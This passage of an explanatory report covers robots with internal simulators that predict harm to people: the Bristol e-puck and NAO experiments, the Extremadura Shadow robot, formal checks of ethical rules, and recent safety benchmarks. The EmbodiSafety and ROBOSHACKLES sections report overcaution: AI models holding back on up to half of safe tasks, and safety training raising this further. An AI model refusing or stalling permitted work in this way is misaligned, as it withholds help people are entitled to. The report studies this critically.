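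This happened because the robot scored one action at a time. By standing in one place it could usually stop only one proxy human, so in the simulation the other always reached its table and scored 0.076. The robot's choice therefore depended on how far from danger the rescued one would stop. Suppose the robot could halt the slower proxy human 0.8 metres from its table, or the faster one 0.4 metres away. Saving the slower one gives a total score of 1.07 (0.996 + 0.076) and saving the faster one gives 0.89 (0.818 + 0.076), so the robot saves the slower one.

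A robot that could plan two steps ahead might do better. It could stop the faster proxy human first, then go to the slower one, which would still be on its way. Both would then be safe, with a sum of about 1.8 if each stopped at least 0.4 metres from danger and one or both stopped well clear of it. The NAO's engine never simulated this plan, because in each simulation the robot stayed at the first position it moved to.

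The robot's preference for the slower person is a fault when it could have saved both, because going to the slower one first may needlessly lose the faster one. If it could save only one, the preference would be defensible, since it is more likely to reach the slower person in time.

In ten further runs the team set both proxy humans to the same speed. Small random differences in how they walked still made one of them slower, and the robot tried to save that one. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield shows five NAO trials in which the robot starts midway between the two proxy humans. In three of them it set off toward one and then appeared to switch to the other. Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive".

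The scoring formula probably contributed to this. Its curve is almost flat beyond about half a metre, so halting someone 0.8 metres from danger scores 0.996 and halting someone 1.1 metres away scores 0.9998. When two proxy humans are evenly matched, a difference of a few thousandths decides which one the robot saves, and a slight error in its estimate of their speeds can reverse that from one second to the next. The preprint's 0.2 margin does not prevent such reversals because it compares the best option with the worst. If any option saves nobody, the margin is easily met whichever rescue is ahead.

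The journal version changed this test so that the layer enforced the best option only if it beat the next best by at least 0.2, which Vanderelst and Winfield say avoided needless switching. Taken literally, however, the new test would stop the layer from enforcing either of two equally good rescues, because neither would beat the other by 0.2. A safer version would compare the best option with what the robot was already doing. This would still limit needless switching, but a tie between two rescues would not block both.

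Indecision did less damage here than in the e-puck trials. *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016) captions a video of the NAO dilemma "our indecisive robot can save them both". A single clip doesn't establish a success rate, but the NAO's greater speed advantage would have given it more time to recover after switching targets.

The e-puck team deliberately gave its robot no rule for choosing between two people. The NAO, however, added up the safety scores and took the highest sum, which amounted to a rule that favoured slower people. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that they had not foreseen this behaviour and that it could be regarded as unethical.

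The researchers proposed formal verification as a remedy, rather than concluding that ethical robots were a bad idea. In formal verification, software checks a program's decisions against a stated requirement, and they argued that a separate ethical layer makes this easier. But someone has to state the requirement first. A checker could have caught the robot's preference for slower people only if the team had specified that it should first save whoever would reach danger soonest, a requirement they recognized after watching the robot violate it.

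The group dropped the single score in a later design. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues found that combining everything into one number made the robot's decisions hard to understand and verify. They had the simulator report each quantity separately, including the person's and the robot's distance from danger, and wrote explicit rules for the order of priority.

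## Predicting where a person is going and what will happen

The Bristol robots could predict their proxy humans because the proxies were simple machines that the same team had programmed. A consequence engine has to predict the robot, the surroundings and the person, and the person is by far the hardest. The robot's movement is easy to simulate, and furniture mostly stays where it is. But a person does not announce her destination, notices some obstacles and overlooks others, can change her mind halfway across a room, and may react to the robot.

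The robot lets a person get hurt if its model wrongly predicts that she will turn away from danger, and interrupts her unnecessarily if the model wrongly predicts that she will walk into it.

Researchers have tried several ways to predict where a person will go. The simplest extends her current path in a straight line, as the e-puck's engine did. This needs only her position, speed and heading, but it fails as soon as she turns. The NAO predicted further ahead by inferring her goal from her gaze, though only between two known tables. In a "like-me" simulation, the robot uses its own path planner to predict her route, assuming she would get to a destination the way it would. Learned prediction uses a model trained on video or recorded movement instead of rules written by an engineer.

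### Five proxy humans in a corridor

Christian Blum and Winfield ran the corridor experiment with Verena Hafner of the Humboldt University of Berlin to compare straight-line prediction with a plain reflex. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, one e-puck had to travel two metres down an arena a metre wide, past five proxy humans with random starting positions and speeds.

The reactive controller headed straight for the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away, while the other controller used the consequence engine. The team ran both from the same starting positions and randomly assigned the e-pucks' roles, because no two drive quite alike. It did this 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation, and measured the share of each run that the robot spent with a proxy human inside a 22-centimetre safety radius.

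| Average per run | Reactive robot | Robot with consequence engine |
|---|---|---|
| Time with a proxy human too close, real robots | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Time with a proxy human too close, simulated robots | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Distance travelled, real robots | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Time to reach the goal, real robots | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

The real robots spent about five seconds per run too close to someone, compared with well under one second for the simulated robots. Winfield's later summary gave the likelihood of this as zero, which is nearly right for the simulated robots but not for the real ones. In the simulated runs, the same program produced both the prediction and the world being predicted, so the two matched almost perfectly. The match was worse with real robots, even though a motion-capture system tracked every robot precisely and the engine had an exact copy of the proxies' program.

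The comparison favours the engine somewhat. The team deliberately set the safety radius much wider than the range of the infrared sensors, so the reactive robot could not detect most of the intrusions that counted against it. Its reflex still prevented collisions. The experiment therefore shows that prediction lets a robot keep its distance in a crowd, but it provides little evidence on whether prediction prevents collisions that a reflex would allow. The engine also made the robot's journey 37% longer and 61% slower to complete. Time rose more than distance because the robot could also stop and wait.

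The team had the engine vary the simulation horizon for each action between 7.5 and 15 seconds. If an action looked safe, the engine lengthened the horizon by half for the next cycle, and if it looked dangerous, the engine cut the horizon by a fifth and simulated the action again at once. A longer horizon is not always better, because the prediction error grew with the horizon and, in a crowded corridor, almost any path leads to an encounter if the robot follows it for long enough. A robot with an unlimited horizon would rate every action as dangerous and freeze. Blum, Winfield and Hafner suggest giving distant dangers less weight.

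The same effect would be a problem for a robot that looks after someone else. If it predicts far enough ahead, most walks through a furnished room will pass close to something, so the robot would have a reason to step in on many of them.

Blum, Winfield and Hafner say the proxies at best represent people too absorbed in their phones to notice where they are going. They defend this simplification by citing research in which simple rules reproduce how pedestrians move on a pavement and how crowds move in a panic. The defence is fair for crowds, where the robot only has to predict roughly where people will be, but it helps little with one person in her own living room, where the prediction depends on whether she has seen the object on the floor.

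### Simulating the person as if she were the robot

Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, tackled that problem at the University of Extremadura in Spain. Although the title refers to caregiving robots, their robot, Shadow, is a laboratory machine. It has a rectangular base on four wheels, a 360-degree camera and a laser scanner. Software recognises the objects and people in the camera image and estimates which way each person is facing. Shadow could therefore find the person and the hazard with its own sensors, unlike the Bristol robots.

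In the test scenario, a person is about to cross a room to a couch, and a ball lies on the floor in her way. Shadow has no speaker, and all it can do is drive to an object it can see.

One algorithm guesses what the person intends and whether it is dangerous:

1. The robot lists the objects in the person's field of view and treats each one as a possible destination.
2. It cannot tell from a distance how far up or down she is looking, so it tries a range of gaze angles for each destination.
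3. For each angle, it uses its own path planner to work out a route to the destination, avoiding only the obstacles that she would see at that angle.
4. It moves a simulated person along the route in the complete scene, including whatever she cannot see. If she bumps into something, the robot marks that intention as dangerous.

Steps 3 and 4 separate the room as she sees it from the room as it is. A straight-line prediction cannot do this because it does not account for what she has noticed.

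The other algorithm looks for a remedy. For each dangerous intention, the robot simulates driving to each object in view, then reruns her simulated walk with itself standing there. The robot is much bigger than a ball, so the simulated person sees it and walks around it. If she no longer hits anything, the robot actually makes that move. It ignores moves that it could not complete before she reached the obstacle.

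The number of simulations grows quickly. One person with five possible destinations and four gaze angles requires 20 simulations, and each dangerous intention among them requires up to five more. A second person doubles the number. Zapata and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest simulating the most likely destinations first, for instance by learning the person's habits.

The like-me assumption gives the robot a model of purposeful movement without training data, but it treats the person as planning tidy routes around obstacles, as the robot does. Someone who steadies herself on the furniture or uses a walking frame takes a different route. The algorithm also treats the person as knowing only what she can see at that moment. If she put the ball there herself, she may remember it and step over it without looking down.

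### What the trials in Extremadura found

Zapata and colleagues began with 180 simulated runs, varying the positions of the robot, the ball and the person within a radius of 1.5 metres. The person always walked straight to the couch at half a metre per second. The team discarded 13 runs in which the robot detected no intention. In the remaining 167, the robot was right 79.6% of the time and missed no dangers. Its precision (the share of its alarms that were real) was 0.61. The team attributes the false alarms to errors in the laser measurements and to inaccurate sizes for the person and the obstacle in the internal simulator.

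The robot missed none of the roughly 53 real dangers in the trials, but the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs up to about 7%. That record also excludes 13 discarded runs. A robot that detects no intention raises no alarm, so if those runs were dangerous as often as the others, it would have missed about four people.

When the robot detected a collision, it found a move that would prevent it in only 85% of runs. If that share applies to the real dangers, in about eight cases it detected the collision but found no way to prevent it.

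The robot took 0.75 seconds on average to find a remedy after detecting a collision, and it then had to drive into position. The simulated person covered 37 centimetres in those 0.75 seconds, whereas someone walking at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second would cover just over a metre.

In one of the other two experiments, six volunteers steered the simulated person with a joystick, watching through a virtual camera angled so that they could not see the ball. All six went around the robot when it came into view, and so avoided the ball. In the other, five people walked across a real room toward a chair while reading a sheet of paper, with a backpack on the floor in their way. (Shadow's software recognised a backpack more reliably than a football.) Nobody had told them about the robot. In all five trials it detected the walker and moved close to the backpack. The walkers showed varying degrees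 of surprise, changed course and carried on to the chair.

These results are encouraging, but they come from eleven people. Neither experiment included runs without the robot, so we don't know how many walkers would have tripped without it. The walkers also knew about the backpack, because they had been told to ignore it. The real trials do show that a robot, using its own sensors, can spot a distracted walker and change her path before she reaches the obstacle.

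### How many of the alarms would be real

The simulated runs suggest that false alarms would be a much bigger problem in a home than the precision of 0.61 implies. Zapata and colleagues published percentages, from which this report calculates the counts in this table and the estimates that follow.

| | Robot raised an alarm | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Person was heading for the obstacle | about 53 | 0 |
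| Person's path was clear | about 34 | about 80 |

The robot raised false alarms in 34 of the 167 runs (20.35%). If 61% of all alarms were real, there were about 53 real ones, since 53 ÷ (53 + 34) ≈ 0.61. In the remaining 80 runs, the robot correctly raised no alarm. (Because of rounding, 54 real alarms and 79 runs without one would fit equally well.) So when the path was clear, the robot raised an alarm in 34 of 114 runs, or about 30%.

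About a third of the runs were dangerous, because the researchers kept placing a ball near the route. If only one walk in 200 were dangerous, and the robot still caught every danger and raised a false alarm on 29.8% of safe walks, it would raise about 59 false alarms for each real one. Someone who crosses a room 40 times a day would see the robot set off toward an obstacle about 12 times a day, but would be in danger only about once in five days. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

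The rate of one in 200 is only an illustration, and the 30% might not carry over to a home. Nearly every simulated run had a ball close to the route, so near misses were more common than they would be on a tidy floor. On the other hand, the simulated person had one destination and never looked where she was going. Zapata and colleagues assumed that people always take the risky path, so their trials had no false alarms caused by a walker who had noticed the ball and was about to go around it. Those would probably be the most common false alarms in a home.

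Zapata and colleagues argue that missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and they report a score that weights the two accordingly. They are right about any single walk, but false alarms add up, and how much they burden the walker depends on what the robot does. A robot that draws attention to a backpack by rolling up beside it surprises the walker for a moment, whereas one that blocks her way burdens her more.

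A robot could reduce false alarms by waiting, since its prediction improves as the person gets closer to the hazard. But waiting uses up time it needs to get there.

### Learning to recognise the last moment to intervene

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a set of tests that Google DeepMind released in September 2025 for large AI models trained on text, images and video. One question in the tests is how long a robot can safely wait before acting. Such models could help a robot recognise many more kinds of danger. Shadow's simulator models only collisions, so it would miss the danger to a three-year-old who has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, one of the cases ASIMOV-2.0 draws on.

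The tests draw on reports from about 100 American emergency departments. In the 319 written scenarios, a model chooses the most likely injury from four options, then judges what effect a proposed action would have. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% on the most likely injury. The best models scored 74% on the effect of the action and 66% on the severity of the remaining risk. The models were better at recognising a danger than at predicting the result of intervening, which is what a consequence engine is meant to do.

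For the video part, the researchers used a video generator to turn injury reports into clips of 5 to 10 seconds in which a safe scene becomes dangerous. Five people watched each clip and marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could still have prevented the injury. The researchers kept the 287 clips on which the five roughly agreed, with a standard deviation below one second. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.75 seconds of the human answer on average, and within half a second on 56% of the clips. That is a good result given how much the human answers were allowed to differ. But the models were worse at naming the danger on video than in text. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower.

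The clips can't be used to work out when a particular robot should move, because the last moment to act depends on how far away the robot is and how fast it can travel, and the viewers had to guess both. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines this moment more precisely for 438 videos of household robots doing something dangerous themselves. It marks when the danger becomes visible and when it becomes unavoidable, and sets the deadline for a warning 200 milliseconds before the danger becomes unavoidable. That may be enough time for a robot to halt its own arm, but it is far too little to rescue someone walking into danger, because the NAO in the Bristol experiments covered less than two centimetres in that time.

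All 438 videos contain a hazard, as did all the early e-puck rescues. A system that raised the alarm at every video would therefore detect every hazard, and could lose marks only for raising it at the wrong time. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also includes safe tasks. It gives a model an instruction and one or more pictures of a scene, and the model decides whether the robot should go ahead, refuse, ask a question or add a safeguard. In the longer tasks, the model can also decide that the robot should recover from a failure or call for human help.

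Claude Opus 5.5, which made the most fully correct decisions, held back on 49% of the safe single-picture tasks and 42% of the safe longer ones. GPT-6-Astra held back on 42% and 26%. Both went ahead without a needed safeguard in only 3% to 7% of cases. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, held back on only 2% of the safe single-picture tasks but went ahead on 65% of those that needed caution. After Cui and colleagues trained the small model on 40,000 safety examples, it made no dangerous decisions to proceed on the longer tasks, but it held back on 72% of the safe ones, up from 47%.

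The EmbodiSafety figures show that the newest models have the same bias as Shadow, and that training for safety can make it worse. They are not false-alarm rates for rescues, because the instructions in EmbodiSafety concern the robot's own work.

### ProAgent and the cost of thinking slowly

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, trained a system called ProAgent specifically to judge when to step in. Most robots wait for an instruction, but ProAgent, built mainly at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China, watches a video stream and can act without one, such as by warning someone about a pan that is boiling over. A small timing model decides several times a second whether to respond or stay silent, and a larger model then decides what to say or do. The team trained the timing model on 224,268 sequences from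 about 20,000 videos, including stretches in which the right decision was to do nothing.

In one test, Yang and colleagues gave ProAgent either a specific goal or only a general role, such as kitchen assistant, and compared its responses with the moments that human annotators had marked. ProAgent responded at unmarked moments 0.04 times a minute with a specific goal and 0.18 times a minute, or about 11 times an hour, with a general role. The system with the next-best score in the general role did so 7.65 times a minute. Some of ProAgent's responses at unmarked moments may have been useful, since the annotators did not mark every moment when help would have been welcome.

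ProAgent responded sparingly, so it missed opportunities. Its F1 score, which combines the share of marked moments it caught with the share of its responses that were on target, was 42% with a specific goal and 33% with a general role. Because it gave so few stray responses, most of the shortfall must come from moments it missed.

The balance was different when the researchers told the timing model exactly what to watch for and scored only its first response. Out of 250 cases, it responded within two seconds of the right moment in 143, too early in 71, too late in 10 and not at all in 26, so two thirds of its errors were premature responses. The large general models were on time more often, with Gemini 3.7 Flash at 80%, GPT-6 at 73% and Claude Fable 5 at 72%, compared with 57% for ProAgent's timing model.

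That test set no time limit for computing an answer. When Yang and colleagues put the systems on a small robot, Reachy Mini, the order changed. These are the results for 20 cases in which the robot had to warn someone of an emerging error or risk:

| System | Average timing error | Completion score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 1.26 s | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3 | 1.62 s | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.5VL 27B | 2.35 s | 0.72 |
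| GPT-6-Astra | 4.08 s | 0.71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.39 s | 0.33 |

Speed probably explains much of the difference. In the video test, the GPT, Gemini and Claude models took about 15 to 20 seconds on average to produce their first words, partly because their answers travelled over a network, while ProAgent took about one second. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 20 metres in 15 seconds. Even ProAgent's average error of 1.26 seconds equals about 1.8 metres of walking. That is too much for a robot that has to reach a spot before the person does, though it may be good enough for a spoken warning about a pan.

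In one recorded scene, a person slumps onto a sofa and the robot comes over and stays nearby. Yang and colleagues caution that coming closer does not show that the robot helped, and that inferring a need is different from having permission to act on it. In their design, people set the system's role and permissions beforehand, and the system has to identify when to act within those limits.

### Simulators that learn from video

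The e-puck's engine and Shadow's both relied on simulators that engineers built by hand. Many researchers now train the simulator instead. A learned world model takes the current camera image and a proposed action and predicts what the camera would show afterwards. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes systems that run several candidate actions through such a model, then rank them or reject the unsafe ones. These systems use the same generate-and-test loop as a consequence engine, with learned predictions in place of programmed physics.

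*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the clearest tests. A robot arm plans a short burst of movement, and its world model generates a rough picture of the result. A small separate network, Safe-Guard, uses that picture, the current view and the planned commands to estimate the risk. If the risk is too high, the arm retreats a little and plans again. In simulation, it stops after three rejections in a row. Like the Bristol ethical layer, Safe-Guard is detachable, so engineers can fit it to other robots without retraining them.

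The team trained Safe-Guard on 25,434 labelled examples, which they made by deliberately spoiling good movements, for example by loosening the grip so that an object slipped, and recording what happened. In simulated trials of familiar tasks, Safe-Guard cut the share with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%, with no loss of task success. In 60 staged hazards with a real arm, it cut the number that went wrong from 43 to 6. On 300 separate questions about whether a movement was dangerous, Safe-Guard scored 94%, against 73% for GPT-6-Astra and 63% for Claude Opus 5.5, neither of which was trained for the task or saw the predicted pictures.

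Safe-Guard checks only what the robot itself is about to do. People appear in its training mainly as a hand that a knife might touch, and it does not predict where anyone is walking. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its scores on dangerous and on safe movements, was 92%. If its errors were evenly split, it would reject about 8% of safe movements. Each false alarm would delay the arm for a moment before it tried again, whereas a false alarm from an engine that watches over a person would interrupt that person.

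Learned simulators have a weakness that matters for rescue. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that small errors accumulate over a long prediction, and that a planner tends to pick the actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If a robot compares 30 imperfect predictions and takes the best, it will often take one that looks best because it is wrong. The paper's example is a robot whose model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot cannot stop in time. Shadow's hand-built simulator could make mistakes too, but an object still stored in its memory could not drop out of the simulation.

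These predictions usually treat a person as just another moving shape, although some researchers have begun to model how people react to a robot's initiative. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a language model to simulate a resident whose household robot sometimes acts unasked. After the robot puts a laptop on the sofa, for example, the model is given the resident's plans for the next two hours and predicts whether she would move it back, accept the change or skip what she had planned. This represents a person in much more detail than a straight-line path does, but the model's predictions may differ from what residents actually do.

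Training and testing can also push learned systems toward doing nothing. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tests whether robots stop in scenes where moving could injure someone, and counts anything more than a tiny movement as unsafe. Most of the robot control models tested moved in every scene. Safety training cut one model's unsafe rate from 98.9% to 9.7%, with the highest remaining rate, 18%, in scenes with a risk of falling. It makes sense to teach a robot holding a knife to freeze, but a robot that hurried to help someone at the edge of a hole would fail under the same scoring.

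### Home robots on sale in 2026

There is no good evidence that any home robot on sale in 2026 physically steps in to keep a person from harm. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) note that more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked in private homes, and that companies such as Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X are developing robots for the places where people live and work. They are mainly concerned with keeping such robots from injuring people themselves. They list inaccurate prediction of human movement as one way active safety can fail, and warn that robots that only avoid people may stop so often that they become useless.

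They propose that a robot should estimate the safety margin for each action pessimistically, so that the real margin would rarely be lower. It should then choose an action whose estimated margin is acceptable, or fall back on a behaviour its designers chose in advance. That fallback will often be stopping, though not for a robot that is also meant to rescue people, as the hole example showed.

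## Rules, proofs and explanations for the robot's decision

A robot that can predict the outcomes of its actions still has to choose an action. The first Bristol robots used a formula that gave each action a single total. The total is quick to compute, but it doesn't show why the robot chose that action. Winfield therefore worked with Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, on explicit rules for choosing based on the same simulated outcomes. People can read such rules, and software can check them exhaustively.

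### An order of priority in place of a total

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes a version of the e-puck's engine in which the designer sets an order of priority among those affected, with humans before robots, and a severity for each outcome, such as 10 for falling into the hole and 4 for a collision. The engine simulates every action and keeps only those with the lowest severity for humans. From these it keeps the ones with the lowest severity for the robot, and the robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

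In the hole example, the robot still bears right. Its own safety and its errand matter only when it chooses between actions that are equally good for the woman, so the engineers no longer have to find weights that produce this result.

The size of the severity scores still matters when several people are in danger, because the engine adds up the scores for all humans. Three collisions total 12 and one fall totals 10, so with these scores the robot would let one person fall to avoid bumping into three. This could not happen in the tests, which had only two humans.

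The paper describes other weaknesses. The rules cannot allow a robot to come slightly too close to a person in order to save itself from destruction. They also treat an outcome as equally bad in every context, which is probably too simple for a home, where a person's privacy can conflict with the need to report a problem.

### Checking every case

A model checker is software that explores every state a program can reach and checks whether a stated property holds in each one, whereas ordinary testing runs the program on only a sample of cases. If the property fails, the checker reports the steps that led to the failure. The method needs a finite number of states, so it cannot be used on a physical arena, where a robot can be in endlessly many positions.

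The team therefore rewrote the engine in Java, the language its checker could handle, and replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving toward the hole.

| Question about the grid | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the robot always reach its goal? | Proved |
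| Do both humans always stay out of the hole? | No, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human |
| If the robot detects that a human is in danger and has a safe path there, does that human stay out of the hole? | Proved for each human |
| How often does each human fall? | The first never, the second 71.9% of the time |

The third result is compatible with the fourth because its guarantee did not apply when both humans were in danger. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. The team called this an artefact of the setup and noted that the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random among equally good squares.

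The 71.9% came from a second checker, PRISM, which calculates probabilities. That figure is exact for the grid but poorly predicts the results with the e-pucks, which failed to rescue either proxy human in 42% of runs. The real robot could not cross the arena in one step, and the real proxies drove steadily toward the hole instead of moving at random.

A separate check did not depend on the grid. The team gave the engine four abstract actions and let the checker assign each one any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the human collides, the robot falls, the robot collides. That makes 16 combinations per action and 65,536 cases in total. In all of them, the engine chose an action that let the human fall only when every other action did so too. It chose one in which the robot fell only when every alternative made the robot fall, the human fall or the human collide.

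This kind of proof is more useful because it shows that the engine follows its priorities whatever the simulator's output. But it covers only the cases the team described. No action in the check could involve more than one human collision, so the checker could not find the problem that occurs with three, which would break the first of these two properties.

### Beliefs and rules on a real robot

When Vanderelst and Winfield published their NAO experiments in a journal, they presented simulation as an alternative to the logical reasoning that dominated robot ethics. Bremner and colleagues combined the two on the same kind of robot. They wanted ethical reasoning to have three properties:

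- Proactive: the robot can come up with an action of its own when doing nothing would break an ethical principle.
- Transparent: people can inspect the reasoning behind a decision, and the robot could potentially explain it to them.
- Verifiable: engineers can prove that the reasoning respects the values written into it.

They wrote the decision part in a belief-desire-intention style, which borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act for reasons. Beliefs are statements that the program treats as true, though they may be wrong. Desires are long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Rules determine what the program does when it holds certain beliefs or goals. The robot's ethical module used only beliefs and rules, so a "belief" here is little more than a stored statement.

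About once a second, the robot went through these steps:

1. Its ordinary controller proposed going to one of the two tables, A or B.
2. The simulator ran each option and reported the results separately, including how close the person and the robot would come to danger.
3. If both options left the person too close to danger, the module recorded the belief that the robot needed a new plan. A planner then added three points on her predicted path, beginning with the earliest that the robot could reach in time.
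4. The module compared all the options, first by the person's distance from danger, then by how well they carried out any order, then by the robot's distance from danger.
5. If options were still equal, it used a tie-breaker. When the person was far from danger, it preferred the point where the robot would wait longest for her, since a long wait leaves room for errors in the prediction. When she was close, it preferred the shortest walk, since a NAO may fall over while walking.

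Each comparison in step 4 had a threshold, and options that both passed it counted as equal. In the earlier NAO design, a difference of a few thousandths in the score could decide which person the robot went to. With a threshold, small changes in the sensor readings matter much less.

Suppose a person is walking to table A, which is dangerous, while the robot is on its way to B and has no orders. The threshold for both distances is 1.5 metres, as in most of the experiments. The distances below are illustrative.

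| Option | Person's final distance from A | Robot's final distance from A |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on to B | 0.5 m | 2.0 m |
| Go to A | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| First point on her path | 1.9 m | 1.4 m |
| Second point | 1.6 m | 1.1 m |
| Third point | 1.3 m | 0.8 m |

Only the first two points keep her more than 1.5 metres from A, and they count as equally good for her. The next comparison that applies is of the robot's own safety. Both points are too close to A for the robot to be safe, but the first is farther away, so the robot goes there. The real robot made the same choice for the same reason.

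Bremner and colleagues repeated the four earlier experiments without the tie-breakers, then ran the human-safety test again with them, and reported one representative run of each. They now counted anything within a metre of the table as dangerous. This corrected a flaw in the earlier trials, where the proxy human would have stopped at a safe distance anyway.

In the first rescue run, the simulator's estimate of the robot's travel time was wrong, and the robot reached the proxy human from the side instead of meeting it on its path. With the tie-breakers, the robot chose a point further along, got there early and stood directly in the proxy human's way. This interception was better but happened much closer to the danger, partly because the team had lowered the threshold to one metre for that run.

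### Three options, three days

The team then checked the module for the case in which the person has given an order. The checker did not supply distances. It supplied every possible answer to each comparison (one option better, the other better, or no difference), so the results do not depend on any particular positions in the arena. The three properties correspond to Asimov's laws:

- The robot never chooses an option that endangers the person if another would leave her safer.
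- If its choice serves the order less well than another option, that option was more dangerous for her.
- If its choice is more dangerous for the robot than another option, that option was worse for her or served the order less well.

| Options compared | States explored | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, no assumptions | Not completed | Abandoned after a week |
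| Three, with assumptions | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

By a rough count, any two options can compare in 54 ways, with three possible answers on each of three measures and two on the tie-breaker. Three options make three pairs and about 157,000 combinations, while five make ten pairs and about 2 × 10¹⁷, which is why the work grew so fast.

The assumptions exclude circular comparisons, in which option 1 is better than 2, 2 is better than 3 and 3 is better than 1. No option is then best, so the module selects nothing. The checker quickly found this failure when the team asked whether the robot always chooses something. The assumption is reasonable because real distances cannot form such a circle, which Bremner and colleagues proved informally.

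A bigger gap is that the team checked only three options. They argued that three was enough because the planner adds three points, but in the rescues the module chose among five options, including the two tables. The result probably extends to five because the rules compare options two at a time, but the checker did not establish that.

Speed is less of a problem than the table suggests, because the check happens once, before anyone uses the robot. The team also wrote software that translates the module's Python code into a form the checker can read, so an engineer who changes a rule can run the check again without building a new model by hand. This improved on the 2015 work, which required rewriting the whole engine.

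### What the proof leaves out

The proofs cover the robot's choice given the simulation's results, but not whether those results match the real room or person. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a robot will always do the right thing in an unpredictable world, but say "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons".

Suppose the woman walking toward table A intends to turn toward the window just before she reaches it. The simulator predicts that she will stop half a metre from the table, the module compares its five options correctly, and the robot blocks her way unnecessarily, even though every proved property still holds. Similarly, proving Shadow's decision rule correct would not have removed any of its false alarms, because they came from the measurements and the simulation.

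The simulator in these experiments made four assumptions about the person: she walks in a straight line, she is heading for one of the objects, she does not know which objects are dangerous, and she stops if the robot comes within half a metre. The robot could test the first against what it saw, and the last when it got in her way. It could not test the third, which matters most to someone who knows about the danger and has decided to go ahead anyway.

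Dennis and Fisher proposed a design in which separate components gather evidence about safety, privacy and other concerns, and a central "arbiter" applies the rules to that evidence. Engineers can then prove properties of the arbiter and test the other components for accuracy. Dennis and Fisher also point out that simulation is not an effective way to establish risks to a person's free will and autonomy. A proved rule about safety would therefore need another source of information to take the person's wishes into account.

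Monitoring while the robot is running could close part of the gap. Bremner and colleagues describe a method that turns the assumptions behind a proof into a monitor, which raises an alert when one of them no longer holds. A similar monitor could detect that a person has left her predicted path and signal the robot to stop relying on that prediction, but it could not detect what she knows.

### Checking the rules against each other

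Even if a program follows its rules as written, those rules can conflict. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, look for such conflicts in rules for ALMI, a prototype home-assistance robot. One rule tells the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. If the person does not agree, the robot must not call during those four minutes. Another rule tells it to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

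Suppose she falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The second rule requires a call before the three-minute mark, but the first forbids one until the four-minute mark. A model checker found this conflict automatically. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which leaves time to call after the alarm. The checker only detects that the rules conflict as written, so choosing one minute is still a human judgement.

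Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, check rules for a medical case in a similar way. Their method finds missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules, and it allows for conditions that are true to a degree, such as high risk. They note that very few models of ethical decision-making come with formal proof and include the 2015 consequence engine among the exceptions. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes running such checks throughout an AI system's development instead of only on the finished system.

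Better rules do not solve the problem with the simulator. ALMI's rule depends on whether a person is on the floor and whether she agrees to a call, which the robot can try to observe, whereas a rescue rule depends on where she will be in several seconds. An error in that prediction would affect the robot's decision even if its rules were perfectly consistent.

### What the robot could truthfully say

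The team left one part of the NAO's first ethical layer unbuilt, the interpretation module. It would have turned the result of the robot's evaluation into a justification that an untrained person could understand. Vanderelst and Winfield give the example of a robot telling a woman that it stopped her from entering room 221 because it considered the room dangerous. In the experiments they recorded only detailed reports of the layer's internal state, and the journal version leaves the module out of the design.

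The later NAO design has most of the raw material for one. It includes an "ethical black box", a recorder modelled on the flight recorders in aircraft, which stores every option with its simulated results, the robot's beliefs, the rule it applied and the comparisons that decided the matter, all with the time. From the example in the table above, the robot could truthfully say this to the woman it has just stopped:

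"I expected you to walk to table A, and my map lists that table as dangerous. I predicted that you would stop half a metre from it, and my limit is one and a half metres, so I stood in your way. I do not know what the danger is. I assumed that you did not know about it."

The log supports the first two sentences. The third is true because the experimenters labelled the table as dangerous without giving the robot a reason. The woman is most likely to dispute the fourth, and a module that translated only the evaluation's result would leave it out. The simulator always assumes her ignorance, so this assumption never appears among the beliefs that the rules use. An honest explanation has to include the assumptions behind the prediction as well as the reasoning that followed from it.

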